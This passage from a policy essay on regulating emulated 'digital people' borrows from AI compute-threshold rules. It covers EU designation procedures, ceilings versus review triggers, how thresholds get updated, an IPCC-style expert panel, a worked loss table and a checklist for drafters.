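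The procedure would need changes too. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is an exception, but must supply evidence. If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission also publishes a list of the models in the class.

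In six months, someone at speed 2 lives through a year and someone at speed 100 lives through 50 years, so a law for digital people should probably allow much faster appeals. It should probably also make the regulator prove the danger, because a harmless person may be unable to prove that they are harmless. A public list would also show employers and neighbours whom the state considers dangerous.

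Designation now has serious consequences for AI companies. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### Ceilings and review triggers

A ceiling forbids anything above the limit, while a review trigger only requires a closer look. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that uses both. It would ban the largest training runs and require approval and monitoring of mid-sized ones. A law for Nadia could similarly let her think at a total rate of up to 4 without approval, require approval between 4 and 10, and forbid anything higher.

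A ceiling is suited to harm that could happen before a review ends. If Nadia could run at speed 100 while officials spent 30 days considering her case, she would have more than eight subjective years to carry out a plan. Requiring approval in advance avoids this, but it makes everyone wait, including a security team that needs to respond to an attack within the hour.

Review triggers are better suited to factors that are only loosely related to danger, such as design changes, because a harmless person who sets one off loses only some time and privacy. This advantage disappears if reviews take years or if reviewers demand to read the person's thoughts. The law should therefore set a deadline for reviews, list the evidence that reviewers may request, and specify what happens if they finish late.

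Reviews also need staff. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, forecasts how many AI models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026. The forecasts range from 25 models to about 2,000. The study recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the Commission's current text.

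Requiring a review of the 20 most capable digital people makes the workload predictable, but it selects them by rank instead of danger. Twenty would face a review even if every digital person were harmless, and the rule would miss nearly all the dangerous ones if there were thousands. For people, it seems better to base the trigger on danger and then pay for enough reviewers.

The review can also depend on what has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes three triggers for AI models already in use. A change in capability would lead to a new evaluation, drift in behaviour to updated documentation, and a change of component to disclosure. According to the paper, existing rules refer to "material change" or "substantial modification" but rarely tie these terms to a clear threshold in behaviour.

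Two of these triggers would carry over to Nadia fairly well. She could be required to notify the regulator when she gets a new module, and to take a new test after a large jump in a dangerous skill. The drift trigger would not carry over well, because people's behaviour drifts as they grow older, change jobs or lose their faith, and a state that kept a file on these changes would be recording their mental content.

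### Who updates the numbers

Any limit on computing will need revision, sometimes upwards. Erben and colleagues point out that better defences in society are a reason to raise a threshold, since a once-dangerous capability may stop being dangerous. If power companies learned to stop attacks by fast minds, for example, Nadia's speed limit could rise from 2 to 5.

The quickest way to update a limit is to link it to a measurement. A regulator could set the computing limit at 1.25 × N × s × c, where c comes from a reference emulation. With N = 2, s = 2 and c = 10¹⁶, the limit is 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Erben and colleagues discuss a similar link for AI, with a threshold ten times below the largest known training run, but warn that companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. In Nadia's case, a company that discovered more efficient code could keep it secret so that the limit stayed loose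 for its own staff.

Regular reviews are harder to manipulate through one measurement, but companies can time their announcements around them. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, and lean towards a permanent expert body that can also act in between. They also propose that regulators publish the expected range of future thresholds, so that the rules don't change unexpectedly while developers are halfway through a project. Digital people would need this warning even more than developers, because a sudden cut could force them to slow down or shut off a copy.

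Experts can estimate how many operations a mind needs, but a legislature has to decide how many harmless people it is willing to restrain to stop one dangerous person. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026), which studies the detection of illicit activity in assets such as cryptocurrency, shows why setting a threshold takes both measurement and judgment. The best threshold depends on how risk scores are distributed, how common the illicit activity is, and how harmful false alarms are compared with missed cases. A fixed threshold can therefore become wrong when these change, even if the scores still rank cases well.

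Suppose there are a million digital people and two possible limits. Under the strict limit, 90% of dangerous people and 5% of harmless ones are over the line. Under the loose limit, the figures are 70% and 1%. Suppose also that the legislature counts one missed dangerous person as equal to 1,000 wrongly restrained harmless people. The total loss is then:

| Share of people who are dangerous | Loss with the strict limit | Loss with the loose limit |
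|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 149,950 | 309,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 59,995 | 39,999 |

If danger becomes ten times rarer, the loose limit becomes the better choice, although the limits work as well as before. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 1,000. If a missed person could kill millions, a legislature might choose a much larger figure, and the calculation would favour almost any restriction. Harmless people therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the calculation, such as a guaranteed minimum of one copy at speed 1.

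The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) offers a model for producing the scientific estimates. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it works. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for expertise and balance. The authors try to reach agreement by discussion instead of voting, express uncertainty on a standard scale and record dissent. Outsiders review the drafts, and a published policy covers conflicts of interest.

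That process has produced six main reports in 37 years, which is far too slow when one new program can cut c tenfold. A panel on digital minds could follow the same rules but issue short updates every six months. Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid, because digital experts would be setting limits on themselves and biological experts on their competitors. The panel should probably include both.

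### A checklist for the drafter

1. Choose the danger, then set the limit on the quantity it depends on most. For a fast attack this is speed, and for an army of loyal copies it is the number of copies. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise comparing any increase in risk with a suitable base case. Here that could be a biological person with the same money and tools.
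2. Work out the computing and memory limits from the limits on speed and copies, and add a margin. Raman and colleagues recommend margins that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. For people, the margin has to leave room for illness and old software as well.
3. Check that the numbers fit real hardware. Holding Nadia's 2 PB in the memory of H100s would take 25,000 chips, which can perform 25 times her original computing allowance. Counting chips would therefore not show whether she obeyed the computing limit.
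4. State whether a person has to exceed one criterion or several, and whether the result is a ban or a review.
5. Name the body that updates each number, the evidence it must publish and the notice it must give. Let the legislature set the minimum that nobody can lose.
6. Measure how much of each allowance people use. A high ceiling may be working even if nobody comes near it, so unused allowance is a warning only if the limit was meant to restrain ordinary use. Barnett gives an extreme case for AI, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If a home computer could run a digital person, a computing limit would be almost impossible to enforce.
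7. For each limit, look for signs that it has stopped working and for the harmless people it affects:

| Limit | Sign that it no longer binds | Harmless people it may restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Most people reach their speed limit with computing to spare | People whose minds need more operations |
| Memory | Copies share most of their data | People whose minds don't fit |
| Subjective speed | People get much more done per subjective hour | Emergency and security teams |
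| Number of copies | Ordinary AI agents do the work of extra copies | Relatives who share an allowance with a copy they never met |
| Changes to design | Outside tools give the same abilities as banned modules | Patients who need treatment |
| Test scores | People who pass the test do things it should have ruled out | Gifted people who use their skill for defence |
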